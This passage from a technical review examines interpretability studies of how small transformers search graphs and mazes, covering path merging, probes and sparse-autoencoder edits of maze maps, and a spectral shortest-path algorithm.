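$$R_{\ell}(v) = R_{\ell-1}(v) \cup R_{\ell-1}(u)$$

Here R_ℓ is the set after layer ℓ. This is path merging again, but it merges whole sets instead of single stretches of path, for all nodes at once.

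The table shows how the sets for nodes 1 and 5 grow in a chain of eight edges, 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8→9, if every merge is as large as possible.

| After layer | Node 1 copies from | Set of node 1 | Set of node 5 | Edges covered from node 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 to 5 | 5 to 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 to 9 | 5 to 9 | 8 |

In layer 4, node 1 already has 5 in its set, and node 5 already has 9 in its own, so one merge covers the remaining four edges. After ℓ layers, the reach is

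$$2^{\ell-1}$$

edges. Backward chaining with deduction heads would need nine layers for this chain, one to prepare the edge list and eight to climb the eight edges. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that the weights of a transformer can implement this kind of doubling.

The algorithm also works backward, with each node storing the nodes that can reach it. In the example with start 8 and goal 6, node 6's set would grow from {6} to {6, 3} and then to {6, 3, 8, 2}. The set includes both parents of node 3, so the model doesn't have to choose between them. The next node on the path must be a child of 8 that is in this set, so it is 3 rather than 4.

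To find out which direction the models search in, the researchers recorded which other node on the correct path each node on that path copied from, using 100 graphs with a look-ahead of 9. In the model trained on look-aheads up to 20, nodes copied mostly from the node one step before them in layers 1 and 2, two steps before them in layer 3, and four steps before them in layer 4. These are the distances in the table, run backward from the goal. In the model trained on look-aheads up to 12, layers 1 and 4 worked mostly backward and layers 2 and 3 mostly forward. Kim and He suspect that the direction depends on the random initial weights.

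### Rebuilding the computation from one prompt

Researchers had used causal scrubbing to test a hypothesis about each attention head in the tree model. Kim and He developed a method that doesn't require guessing the algorithm first. It analyzes one prompt at a time and treats every attention weight as a possible step in the computation. An attention weight measures how strongly one position draws on another in a given layer.

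The researchers first look for the attention weights that affect the model's answer. In the last layer, they zero each weight that the final position places on another position and measure how far the logit of the model's answer falls. They also try setting the weight to a large value, because in some layers a position attended to every other position except one, and that one carried the information. If either change lowers the logit by more than 0.4, they mark the weight as important. They then make the same changes in earlier layers and look for effects on the answer or on the important weights in the last layer.

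Next they work out what each important operation depends on. An attention weight comes from matching two vectors, a query Q from the receiving position j and a key K from the sending position i. The researchers replace one node number throughout the prompt with an unused number, or remove the code that marks one token's location, and compute the vectors again. Then they pair a changed vector with an unchanged one,

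$$\tilde{Q}_j K_i^{\top} \quad \text{and} \quad Q_j \tilde{K}_i^{\top}$$

where the tilde marks the vector from the altered prompt. If the first product differs enough from the original match, the receiving position contains information about the replaced node and the operation uses it. The second product tests the sending position in the same way.

Suppose the position of the 6 in the edge 3→6 copies from the position of the 3 in the edge 8→3, and attention pairs them because the vectors at both positions contain node 3. Replacing 3 with 7 in only one vector would break the match, but replacing node 1 would leave it intact. The researchers would conclude that the operation joins two pieces of path at node 3.

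Finally, they rebuild the computation from the first layer up. At the start, each position holds only its own token and location. They count an operation as explainable if both positions already hold all the features it depends on. The receiving position then also holds those features of the sender. They drop operations that have no explainable connection to the answer, which leaves a tree of operations for a single prompt. The method takes a lot of computation, because a six-layer model with 128 tokens has 98,304 attention weights, and the number of passes grows with that figure multiplied by the number of altered features. Kim and He could therefore use it only on their smaller models.

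### How much the reconstruction proves

The researchers applied the method to 2,000 prompts, 100 with naive graphs and 100 for each look-ahead from 1 to 19. They counted a prompt as explained by path merging if, for every node on the correct path, an unbroken series of merges carried information from that node's token to the final position. In the model trained on balanced graphs of all depths, path merging explained 92 to 99 percent of prompts at every look-ahead. In an untrained network with random weights, it explained only 5 percent of prompts with naive graphs, 5 percent at a look-ahead of 1, and none at greater look-aheads, so the method doesn't find path merging in just any network.

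The model trained on naive graphs is a stricter control, because it has been trained but can't solve the task. At a look-ahead of 5, path merging explains 88 percent of this model's prompts, but the model answers only 26 percent correctly, so at least about 62 percent of prompts are both explained and answered wrongly. The model trained on look-aheads up to 12 has 84 percent of its prompts explained at a look-ahead of 19 and answers 50 percent correctly. When path merging explains a prompt, information about the right nodes reaches the output, but the model may still pick the wrong next node.

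The size of the merges distinguishes good models from bad ones better. A merge is maximal if it joins the largest sets that the two nodes have available at that layer. For instance, if node 2's set already contains node 3 but the merge adds only node 2 to node 1's set, the merge is not maximal. In the model trained on naive graphs, only 23 percent of merges were maximal at a look-ahead of 5. In the model trained on balanced graphs of all depths, 69 to 86 percent were maximal, depending on the look-ahead.

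Kim and He use this to explain why training on look-aheads up to 12 generalizes to 13 and 14 but hardly any further. If every merge were maximal, six layers would reach 32 edges, enough for every graph that fits in the prompt. But the training data never requires a reach beyond 12, so the model can solve the training graphs with smaller merges that happen to reach slightly further than needed. This explanation is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. At a look-ahead of 19, where the model trained up to 12 can only guess, 78 percent of its merges were maximal, compared with 86 percent for the model that solves these graphs.

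The method also can't rule out shortcuts that operate alongside path merging. It discards any attention operation that is neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or the goal, so it would miss a shortcut made of other operations. Kim and He acknowledge that the models may use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples. The criterion also follows only the nodes on the correct path, so the claim that the model builds sets for all nodes in parallel, including those on wrong branches, is still a hypothesis, though it fits the data.

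A more direct test would replace the set stored at one node with a set from another graph and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Without that test, the evidence for internal search is the reconstruction and the model's behavior. The behavior is the stronger evidence, because the balanced generator leaves few local cues for a shortcut to use, and the model still chose correctly in graphs where the right branch looks like the wrong ones for 20 steps.

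### Larger graphs and larger models

The results in the first table come from successful training runs, and many runs don't succeed. Kim and He tested how success depends on graph size by training eight-layer models on balanced graphs, raising the maximum size step by step to about 50 nodes. They repeated each experiment with 14 different sets of random starting weights. A run counted as converged if it reached 99.5 percent accuracy on its training data within 236 million examples. Runs on small graphs usually converged, but the share that did fell toward zero as the graphs grew. Frydenlund reads their plot as showing that fewer than 20 percent of runs converged above 40 nodes.

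The reason can't be too few layers, because a search that doubles its reach with each layer covers 128 edges in eight layers, and no path in a 50-node graph is longer than 49 edges. Too little training may be part of the reason, since the model that succeeded on 41-node graphs was trained on almost four times as many examples as the models in these runs. The experiment therefore shows that learning gets slower and less reliable as graphs get larger, but not that it eventually becomes impossible.

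Wider models didn't help. The researchers fixed the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and trained models with 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters, using four seeds for each. The larger models reached a temporary plateau in the loss sooner, but they weren't noticeably quicker to get from there to a solution. Models with a causal mask and a more modern position encoding, which are closer in design to large language models, showed the same pattern. When the researchers wrote each edge as a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", training again became harder as the graphs grew.

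Another experiment let the model take intermediate steps, which was meant to make the task easier. The steps were those of a depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end and then backs up to the last node with an unexplored child. Given the graph and the nodes visited so far, the model had to output the next node. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but learning still got harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that the total was no lower.

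Training data mattered here too. Randomly generated cases seldom require the model to back up far, and a model trained on them got only 56 percent right when it had to back up two places and 15 percent when it had to back up fifteen. Inserting blank tokens at random between the visited nodes raised these figures to 100 and 87 percent, but did not help with larger graphs.

The other procedure, selection-inference, splits each step in two. The model first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited child, and then names such a child. On large graphs, models did well at selecting the node but poorly at naming the child. This is surprising, because naming a child requires no look-ahead. The model only has to find an edge that leaves the given node and check that its endpoint isn't on the list of visited nodes. So at least some of the difficulty with large graphs must come from handling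 a long, shuffled list of edges rather than from searching deeply.

### Does the scaling claim hold up?

These experiments lead Kim and He to the broad conclusion that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training. They leave open that much larger models might learn to do so, which is a substantial reservation because the largest model they tested has 60 million parameters.

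Frydenlund had nearly finished a study of star graphs before learning of their work, and also found that fewer runs converge as graphs grow and that results differ widely between seeds. The two studies used different optimizers, position encodings and amounts of training, so the problem is unlikely to come from any one of these choices.

Frydenlund also suggests that balanced graphs work so well because, besides blocking shortcuts, they present the same problem at every depth, so the model can learn to search two steps and build on that to search three. Training at one fixed depth removes these easier versions of the problem. Easier versions aren't enough on their own, though, since balanced graphs include them at every size and most runs still fail on large graphs. Frydenlund concludes that graph search may be hard for reasons specific to these experiments, and warns against treating it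 as a stand-in for search in general.

A study of a related task attributes failure to the training data instead of to size. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained models to determine which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with ℓ layers can do this for distances of up to

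$$3^{\ell}$$

edges. The reach triples with each layer because a node can attend to any node whose set overlaps with its own, which may be twice as far away as its set extends, and then copy that node's set as well.

Two-layer models trained on random graphs of 20 nodes were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes. The longest distance in those chains is 9, the most two layers can cover. Ye and colleagues found that training graphs with longer distances caused this failure. Two layers can't solve those graphs by search, so training on them pushes the model toward a shortcut that predicts a connection whenever both nodes have many edges. When the researchers trained only on graphs that the model could solve by search, both simplified and standard transformers learned the actual algorithm.

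This remedy probably wouldn't fix Kim and He's failed runs, because eight layers could already search their graphs in principle. The tasks also differ in how the model receives the graph. Ye and colleagues list all of each node's neighbors, whereas a model that reads a shuffled list of edges has to assemble those lists itself. That would fit the poor results at naming a child, though nobody has tested whether the input format accounts for the difference.

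Whether larger models help may also depend on the graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) tests whether a model can tell if a path leads from one given node to another in a graph stored in its weights. Larger models did better on grids, but there was no comparable improvement on graphs made of many disconnected chains. The nodes of a grid can be given coordinates so that a path leads from one node to another whenever no coordinate decreases between them. A model can therefore answer by comparing coordinates, without following any edges, so the improvement with size isn't evidence of better search.

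*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) provides a rough check at a much greater scale by applying the look-ahead measure to five large language models, including DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Accuracy fell as the look-ahead grew, although R1 and o3-mini, which write out long reasoning before they answer, stayed accurate at greater depths than the models that don't. All five models are now old, so the depths at which they failed are a poor guide to current models. Because the models could write before answering, the test also doesn't measure what they can do in a single pass.

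One of the remedies Kim and He propose is a curriculum that moves from easy graphs to hard ones. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this by proving that a transformer trained first on trees of depth 1 and then on trees of depth 2 can search much deeper ones. In that setting, however, the model discovers a hidden tree by moving from node to node, so it never has to read a long list of edges.

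## Do maze-solving transformers build a map of the maze and use it?

Research on mazes has focused on an earlier step than the studies of trees and graphs did, namely whether a model turns a list of connections into a map before finding a route. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a readable map inside their model in 2023 but had no evidence that the model used it. A year later Spies and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, edited the map inside two larger models and changed the routes.

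In both studies, the prompt lists the open passages in random order, followed by the start and the goal. Three entries of such a list might be

`(0,2) ↔ (0,3) ; (1,3) ↔ (0,3) ; (0,2) ↔ (1,2) ;`

If these are the only passages among the four cells, there is a wall between (1,2) and (1,3), and getting from one to the other takes three moves, through (0,2) and (0,3). Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that their models partly learned the layout of the grid, because the vectors for neighboring cells became similar during training. This layout is the same in every maze, but the open passages vary, and the model can find out which ones are open only from the list.

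### Reading the walls from one vector

Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyzed two models, hallway and jirpy. Hallway has 1.2 million parameters in 6 layers and was trained only on mazes without forks, where no cell has more than two open sides. Jirpy has 9.6 million parameters in 12 layers and was trained on mazes with forks.

They looked for jirpy's map at the token that opens the answer, because this token comes after the whole maze description. For each of the four sides of every cell, they trained a linear probe p that predicts a wall if

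$$R_\ell \cdot p_\ell(x, y, \text{side}) > 0.5$$

where R_ℓ is that token's vector at layer ℓ. A 6×6 maze takes 144 probes, which all read the same 256 numbers. They worked best at layer 2, where they were right more than 90 percent of the time. For comparison, 24 of the 144 sides lie on the outer edge and are always walls, and in a fully connected maze without loops, 70 of the other 120 are open. Predicting walls at the edge and openings everywhere else would therefore be right for 65 percent.

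The probes improved most during the stretches of training when jirpy got better at solving mazes. Hallway never developed a clear map of this kind. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the timing suggestive but incomplete evidence that the map affects behavior. There is also reason for caution because some models in their wider set of training runs solved mazes well without a map that linear probes could read, although the very best models had one.

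Jirpy's routes are another reason to doubt that it uses the map well. The table gives results, in percent, on mazes held out from training, where the model had to write the whole route without help.

| Model | Test mazes | Exactly correct | All moves legal | Reached the goal | First step correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 6×6, no loops | 24.2 | 37.5 | 94.5 | 67.2 |
| Jirpy | 6×6, no loops | 82.4 | 84.0 | 99.2 | 86.7 |
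| Jirpy | 6×6, some loops | 70.7 | 87.1 | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| Jirpy | 7×7, no loops | 29.3 | 29.7 | 98.4 | 60.2 |

On 6×6 mazes without loops, jirpy almost always reached the goal, but 16 percent of its routes contained an illegal move, such as a step through a wall. Hardly any of its wrong routes were legal. A model with a good map and a poor search would probably follow open corridors that lead nowhere instead.

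The illegal moves may still come from bad choices at forks. The training routes are all shortest paths, so they never enter a dead end or turn back, and training doesn't cover what to do after a wrong turn. Some of the routes shown in the paper run into a dead end and then jump to the goal. Jirpy's first step was wrong in 13.3 percent of these mazes, and 17.6 percent of its routes were not exactly correct. If both figures come from the same mazes, about three quarters of the failures began with the first step. A route that crosses a wall is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a map.

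The 7×7 mazes were unfamiliar because jirpy had trained on mazes that were densely connected only within a 6×6 area. On the 7×7 mazes, 70 percent of its routes broke the rules, although nearly all of them still ended at the goal. So the model could still locate the goal, but it often failed to keep to the passages.

### Adjacency heads

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also looked for the components that choose the next cell. They measured how much each attention head's output raises the score of the correct next cell compared with the average of all other tokens. One head they found this way, in the last layer of hallway, attends mostly to cells one move away from the current cell through an open passage. They named it an adjacency head.

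Across 200 examples, some of this head's attention went to cells three, five or some larger odd number of moves away. These are probably neighbors on the other side of a wall. Each move changes the sum of a cell's row and column numbers by one, so two cells that touch, like (1,2) and (1,3) in the example, are always an odd number of moves apart. The head mostly follows the passages but sometimes appears to attend across a wall.

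The evidence does not show that adjacency heads read the map that the probes found, because the heads were found in hallway, which has no clear linear map, and the map was found in jirpy. An attention head could find open neighbors without a map of the whole maze by looking up the entries that contain the current cell, much as a deduction head looks up a parent. In the published version of the study, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2024) call the evidence for adjacency heads preliminary.

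The 2023 paper deferred experiments that change the activations. *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a conference poster by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, still listed the map's causal role as an open question. Spies and colleagues later reported that earlier attempts to steer models along the directions found by probes had failed.

### Collecting each connection at a semicolon

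Spies and colleagues chose the best model for each of two ways of encoding position from a large set of training runs. Both models have six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan, which solved 96.6 percent of its mazes, adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position in the prompt. Vectors for positions beyond the end of the longest training prompt stay untrained. Terry, which solved 94.3 percent, uses rotary encoding, in which the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them, not on their positions in the prompt.

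The semicolon after each connection is a convenient place to store the connection because it comes after both cells. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to the cells one and three places earlier and copy information about them.

Stan's heads divide this work by whether a cell's row and column numbers add up to an even or odd number. One head attends mostly to even cells and another to odd cells. The third either splits its attention between the two ends of a passage or attends to the odd end in place of the second head. Since every passage joins an even cell to an odd one, the heads can collect both ends in whichever order the prompt lists them. In Terry the division is less clear, and each head seems to specialize in either even or odd cells in one region of the maze.

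After about the hundredth token, Stan's heads attend to the tokens five and seven places back instead, so the semicolon receives information about the previous connection. Spies and colleagues trace the usual pattern to Stan's position vectors, but they don't explain the shift. The list for a full 5×5 maze, one of the two sizes used in training, takes 96 tokens, so Stan may have learned later positions differently because they appeared less often in training.

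### One feature or two for each passage

To find out what information the models store at the semicolons, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's activations after the first layer. Each autoencoder represents a vector of 512 numbers using 2,048 features, of which about 21 are active at a time in Terry and 28 in Stan. Replacing the original activations with the reconstructed ones didn't change the models' behavior, so the features capture the information that the later layers use.

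The researchers first tried to identify the feature for a passage by comparing mazes with and without it. This often failed because opening or closing a passage can also change the correct route, which changes the features related to the route. They then turned to decision trees, which classify examples by applying a series of thresholds to individual features, and so show which features matter. Each tree used the features at a semicolon to predict whether the entry before it was a particular passage, such as (4,4) ↔ (4,5). They used 10,000 examples for each passage, half with the passage and half without.

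In Terry, a single feature was enough to identify a passage almost perfectly. In Stan, it took two, one specific to the passage and feature 1422, which was involved for every passage. A second autoencoder trained on Stan gave the same result. Spies and colleagues speculate that Stan does not fully separate its map from information about position.

They compared these features with what the attention heads write. Multiplying a cell's vector by a head's weights gives the head's contribution when it attends to that cell, and adding the contributions for both ends gives a predicted direction for the passage. In Stan, this direction agreed very well with the autoencoder's features only after the researchers combined the two as

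$$e = f - 0.6\,g$$

where f is the feature for the passage and g the general one. They chose the factor 0.6 to get the best match, so some of the agreement comes from the fit, although one number had to serve for every passage. A second check did not depend on this choice. At the semicolon after a passage, they replaced each head's output with its average over 500 examples without that passage. The passage's feature changed, and in Stan the heads that mattered for each part of the grid were the ones that the chessboard pattern predicts.

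Stan's two features may explain why steering with probes had failed. A probe finds one direction that separates mazes with a given passage from mazes without it. In a model like Stan, moving the activations along that direction also changes the general feature, which could disrupt how later layers process every passage. Steering along a single direction should work in Terry.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the model where the probes were first trained. Those probes read the token that opens the answer, not the semicolons. If the later layers take the connections from the semicolons, the map at the opening token may be a copy that nothing else depends on. Editing it would then have no effect, even if the probe isolated each passage well. Running the probes on Terry's semicolons, and then steering with them, would help separate the two explanations.

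### Opening a passage that the prompt does not list

The most direct evidence that these models use their maps comes from switching features on and off. In Terry, feature 250 represents the passage between (1,2) and (1,3). Suppose the prompt contains the three connections at the beginning of this section, which leave a wall between these two cells. The researchers run the first layer, encode the activations as features, set feature 250 to the highest value it reached in a small sample of mazes, and convert the features back into activations. They do this at every semicolon, because a passage missing from the list has no semicolon of its own. The other five layers then run as usual.

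Terry's route goes around the wall when the features are unedited. Switching on feature 250 makes it go straight from (1,2) to (1,3). In the paper's full-maze example, the edited model outputs the route that would be correct if that passage were open. The prompt is unchanged, so the later layers must be using the connection written into the activations.

The edit also creates a kind of maze that neither model trained on. The training mazes had no loops, so each had only one route to the goal. A new passage that shortens the existing route adds a second one, and the model has to choose the shorter of the two. The paper's example suggests that Terry can do this at least sometimes.

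Spies and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 examples for each passage and counted only mazes that the model had solved before the edit. Adding passages worked better than removing them. In Stan, adding worked in 35 percent of cases and removing in none. For Terry, they report success rates by passage, and adding was again generally more effective. Setting every added feature to 10 mostly worked less well than setting each to its own maximum. That maximum can differ greatly between models. For the passage from (4,4) to (4,5), it was 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan.

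Spies and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on signs that a passage is present than on signs that it is absent. The experiment supports this only weakly, because adding a passage and removing one differ in other ways. Adding a passage writes a strong signal at every semicolon in the list, which can be more than 20 places, while removing one changes little except at the single semicolon where its feature was active. The tokens for the two cells also remain in the prompt after a removal, so later layers might recover the connection from them.

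Stan's zero for removals is even weaker evidence of how it uses the map. In a maze without loops, closing a passage on the route would leave no way to the goal, so the test needs a prompt with an extra passage for the edit to remove. Stan already fails on such prompts before any edit, because they list more connections than its training prompts did.

### Reading the maze and using the map

Of all the models trained, only those with rotary encoding, rather than learned positions, generalized at all to mazes with more connections than in training. The 6×6 training mazes were sparsely connected, so a list of connections could be longer than any in training without containing an unfamiliar cell name. But each extra connection adds four tokens, which moves the start and the goal to later positions, where Stan's position vectors may have had little or no training.

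When the researchers instead added a connection by switching on its feature, Stan sometimes handled a maze with more connections than any in training. The prompt stayed the same length, but the rest of the network received one more connection than usual. Stan's failure on longer lists of connections therefore comes at least partly from reading them, since the layers that use the map can sometimes handle an extra connection when it is added directly.

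A 35 percent success rate falls well short of showing that those layers work on larger mazes in general. Each edit added only one passage and left the maze the same size. A full 7×7 maze has 48 passages, twice as many as a full 5×5 maze, and its routes can be much longer. Stan might read all 48 passages correctly and still have too few layers to find the route.

Jirpy's results on 7×7 mazes look like a reading problem of this kind, because the model reached the goal but ignored the walls. Adding the missing connections through features could test this, but the researchers had no such features for jirpy.

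A similar separation appears when researchers give large language models the same maze in different forms. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* uses the maze-dataset library that supplied the mazes for Stan and Terry. On 5×5 mazes, Google's 2025 model Gemini-2.5-Flash found the correct route 86 percent of the time when the prompt listed the connections, but only 34 percent of the time when it drew the maze as a grid of characters. The model wrote out its reasoning both times. It could evidently find routes through mazes this size, so the drop suggests that it had trouble reading the passages from the drawing.

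### From the map to a route

Neither study traces how the later layers turn the map into a choice of direction, and the edits to Stan and Terry don't show whether those layers search. A passage that shortens the route will often point toward the goal, so a model would take it whether it followed the passages to the goal internally or simply headed toward the goal through any open passage. A more informative test would be to open a passage that points toward the goal but leads into a dead end, which a searching model should not take.

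Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained a linear map for each layer of jirpy to translate its activations into a prediction of the next token. Over 50 routes, these predictions gave cells reachable through an open passage a higher probability than cells behind a wall after layer 2, and the difference grew in later layers. This shows when legal moves gain an advantage, but not how the model chooses among the legal moves at a fork.

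The same gap remains for a model of taxi routes that stores a fixed street network in its weights. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a highly faithful map of Manhattan in this model and shows that the model uses it, but concludes that finding the map isn't enough to explain how the model navigates.

Studies of other networks come closer to answering this question. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) examined a network with 27 million parameters that solves 30×30 mazes by repeatedly updating two sets of activations, one faster than the other. Most of the route was in place after the first round of updates. Replacing the faster-changing set with the one from a different maze, from the fourth step on, reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points, so this set holds much of the unfinished route.

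Linear probes could read walls and route cells from this network too, but deleting the directions they had found did no more damage than deleting random ones. Deleting the 50 highest-ranked sparse-autoencoder features also did no more damage than deleting 50 at random. In Terry, by contrast, one feature could open a passage. The tasks also differ. Each position in the larger network receives its own cell, already marked as wall or free, so the network has no list to assemble into a map. The input also enters again at every update, so wall information deleted from the activations can return.

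In this network and a related one, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) added noise to the activations of one cell and measured which other cells changed (*Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*). In the related network, 58 percent of the change in the slower set of activations stayed within one step along the route, compared with 2.6 percent expected by chance. Repeated updates carried these local effects further. This would fit a route that grows from cell to cell, but random noise shows only where information travels, not how the network uses it.

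*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a transformer uses a map to choose a move. Its three-layer transformer receives a record of wandering through a maze instead of a list of connections. Each entry contains a place, a move, the place it led to and whether there was a reward. The model must then choose the best move toward the reward from a given place. One set of test mazes contained binary trees with 127 nodes each. In such a tree, only the six nodes on the way from the root to the reward require a step down to a child, and the model steps up to the parent by default.

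Fang and Rajan propose that the model links entries backward from the reward and tags those on the path between the root and the reward. To choose a move, it looks for a tagged entry that contains the current node. If it finds one, it reads the correct child from that entry. Otherwise, it steps up to the parent node. They tested this decision step by restricting what the final layer could attend to. The model still decided correctly when the layer could attend only to entries containing the current node, but it did worse when the layer could attend only to untagged entries.

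The evidence for the linking is less direct. A linear probe could predict whether an entry was on the path, and its accuracy improved in earlier layers for entries near the reward or far from it, and in later layers for those in between. This order would be expected if the tags spread along the path, but the researchers did not test whether altering the tags changed the choice.

Fang and Rajan conclude that the model doesn't plan a path when it has to move, because blocking its access to the middle of the route made no difference at that point. But if the linking works as they propose, the model has already followed the connections back from the reward before it has to choose, and that still counts as internal search. In open 5×5 grids, the same kind of model worked out the angle to the reward and moved in that direction, which is enough when there are no walls.

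## Can a model find shortest paths without searching step by step?

In an open grid, a model can head toward the goal, as Fang and Rajan's did, because the cells already have a layout. A list of edges has no layout, but a network could create one by giving connected parts of the graph similar coordinates. It could then take whichever edge lies closest to the goal. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) argue that small transformers find shortest paths in roughly this way.

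Their models have only two layers. If a two-layer model climbed from the goal one edge per layer, as the tree model does, it would climb only one edge, because its first layer would have to prepare the edge list. Yet these models find almost all shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes, where a path can have up to nine edges.

### Every connected graph with up to ten nodes

The graphs may contain loops, and their edges can be followed in either direction. The researchers started from a list of all connected graphs with 3 to 10 nodes, about 12 million if graphs that differ only in their node numbers count as one. They set aside 20 percent of these for testing, so no test graph is a renumbered copy of a training graph. They then drew about a million training examples and 500,000 test examples from the two sets, spread as evenly as possible over path lengths and graph sizes.

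A prompt lists each edge as two nodes followed by a marker token, then all the nodes, then the start and the goal. The model outputs the whole path, one node at a time. For each example, the researchers renumbered the nodes and shuffled the edges, the two nodes within each edge, and the node list. If several shortest paths existed, the training example contained only one.

Two-layer models reached 99.42 percent accuracy on the test graphs, while one-layer models could not learn the task. Models with one, two, four or eight attention heads per layer all did well, and accuracy rose with the number of heads. When several shortest paths existed, the models typically gave one of them more than half the probability and divided much of the rest among the others.

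During training, the models first learned single-edge paths, and then accuracy on all longer paths improved together. A method that compares distances instead of extending a search edge by edge should produce this pattern. Maltoni and Ferrara's tree model, by contrast, first learned to predict the nodes near the goal and only later those farther away.

But long paths in such small graphs are easier than they sound, because a shortest path through m nodes leaves at most 10−m nodes off the path. If m is 10, the graph is a line, and the model only has to follow it. Path length was a poor guide to difficulty, and the worst result was the one-head model's on paths of six nodes, not the longest ones.

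### Coordinates from the line graph

The proposed method gives coordinates to edges rather than nodes. It uses the line graph, in which every edge of the original graph becomes a node. Two of these nodes are connected if the original edges share an endpoint. For the path 1–2–3–4, the line graph has three nodes in a row: 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4.

The coordinates come from a matrix called the Laplacian, D − A. The matrix A has a 1 for every connected pair and a 0 elsewhere, and D has each node's number of connections, its degree, on the diagonal. The normalized Laplacian divides each entry by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, which keeps highly connected nodes from dominating. For the three-node line graph, it is

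$$\bar{L} = D^{-1/2}(D-A)D^{-1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} & 0 \\ -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} & 1 & -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \\ 0 & -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. To see why eigenvectors might say something about distance, take any list x with one number for each node. With the plain Laplacian,

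$$x^{\top}(D-A)\,x = \sum_{i \sim j} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

where the sum runs over connected pairs. A small eigenvalue therefore belongs to a list in which connected nodes have similar numbers. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and for the plain Laplacian its eigenvector gives every node the same number, which is useless as a coordinate. The next one, called the Fiedler vector, spreads the nodes out while keeping neighbors close together. The normalized version does much the same, with an adjustment for degree.

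In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2, and the eigenvector for eigenvalue 1 is proportional to (1, 0, −1). So edge 1–2 gets the coordinate 1, edge 2–3 gets 0, and edge 3–4 gets −1. Further eigenvectors can supply more coordinates. The result is called a spectral embedding.

### Spectral Line Navigation

Cohen and colleagues call their algorithm Spectral Line Navigation, or SLN. It first computes the coordinates of all edges and then repeats three steps until it reaches the goal:

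1. Collect the edges that touch the current node c and the edges that touch the goal g.
2. Compute the distance between every edge in the first group and every edge in the second:

$$D_{ij} = \lVert e_{c,i} - e_{g,j} \rVert_2$$

3. Find the smallest distance and move along the edge $e_{c,i}$ that produced it, to node i.

Here $e_{c,i}$ stands for the coordinates of the edge between c and its neighbor i. To get from node 2 to node 4 on the path 1–2–3–4, SLN compares edges 1–2 and 2–3 with the only edge at the goal, 3–4. Edge 1–2 is at distance 2 and edge 2–3 at distance 1, so the algorithm moves to node 3. From there, edge 3–4 is a goal edge, at distance 0, so the algorithm moves to node 4.

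One coordinate was enough for roughly 80 percent of the graphs, but it can fail, for example on a ring of six nodes. One possible Fiedler vector gives the edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1 the coordinates 1, ½, −½, −1, −½ and ½. Going from node 2 to node 6, SLN takes the longer route through node 3 because edges 2–3 and 6–1 have the same coordinate. A second coordinate places the edges on a circle. Edge 1–2 is then closer to a goal edge than edge 2–3 is, so SLN correctly goes through node 1.

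With more coordinates where needed, SLN found a shortest path in 99.32 percent of the test cases, almost the same as the transformer's 99.42 percent. But the comparison favors SLN, because the researchers appear to have increased the number of coordinates for each graph until the algorithm succeeded. This requires knowing the right answer, and they made no similar adjustment for the transformer.

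The number matters because additional coordinates can also do harm. Without its arrows, the earlier five-edge example is a line of six nodes, 4–2–1–3–5–6. Its first two eigenvectors, scaled up by 2, give these coordinates:

| Edge | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1–3 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 3–5 | −1 | 0 |
| 5–6 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the start is 1 and the goal is 6. With only the first coordinate, SLN correctly goes to 3 and then to 5. Edges 3–5 and 5–6 have the same coordinate, so they tie, and the three steps don't determine whether to go on to 6 or back to 3. Adding the second coordinate breaks this tie but makes the first move wrong. Edge 1–2 is now 2.24 from the goal edge and edge 1–3 is 2.61, so SLN goes to 2, continues to the dead end at 4, and then moves back and forth between 2 and 4 forever. A transformer applies the same weights to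 every graph, so if it uses something like SLN, it must avoid this problem in a way that the published algorithm doesn't.

### Evidence from the heads and the edge vectors

The researchers arrived at SLN by examining both layers. In the second layer, they found one kind of head that attends to edges at the current node and another that attends to edges at the goal. Both attend to the marker after an edge, much as later layers of the maze models seem to rely on the semicolons. On a scale where the highest attention in each example is 1, the first kind in the four-head model averaged 0.75 on edges at the current node and 0.03 on other edges. The second kind averaged 0.87 on edges at the goal and 0.04 on others. The head for the current node also gives less weight to the edge the path has just followed, which would break the tie at node 5.

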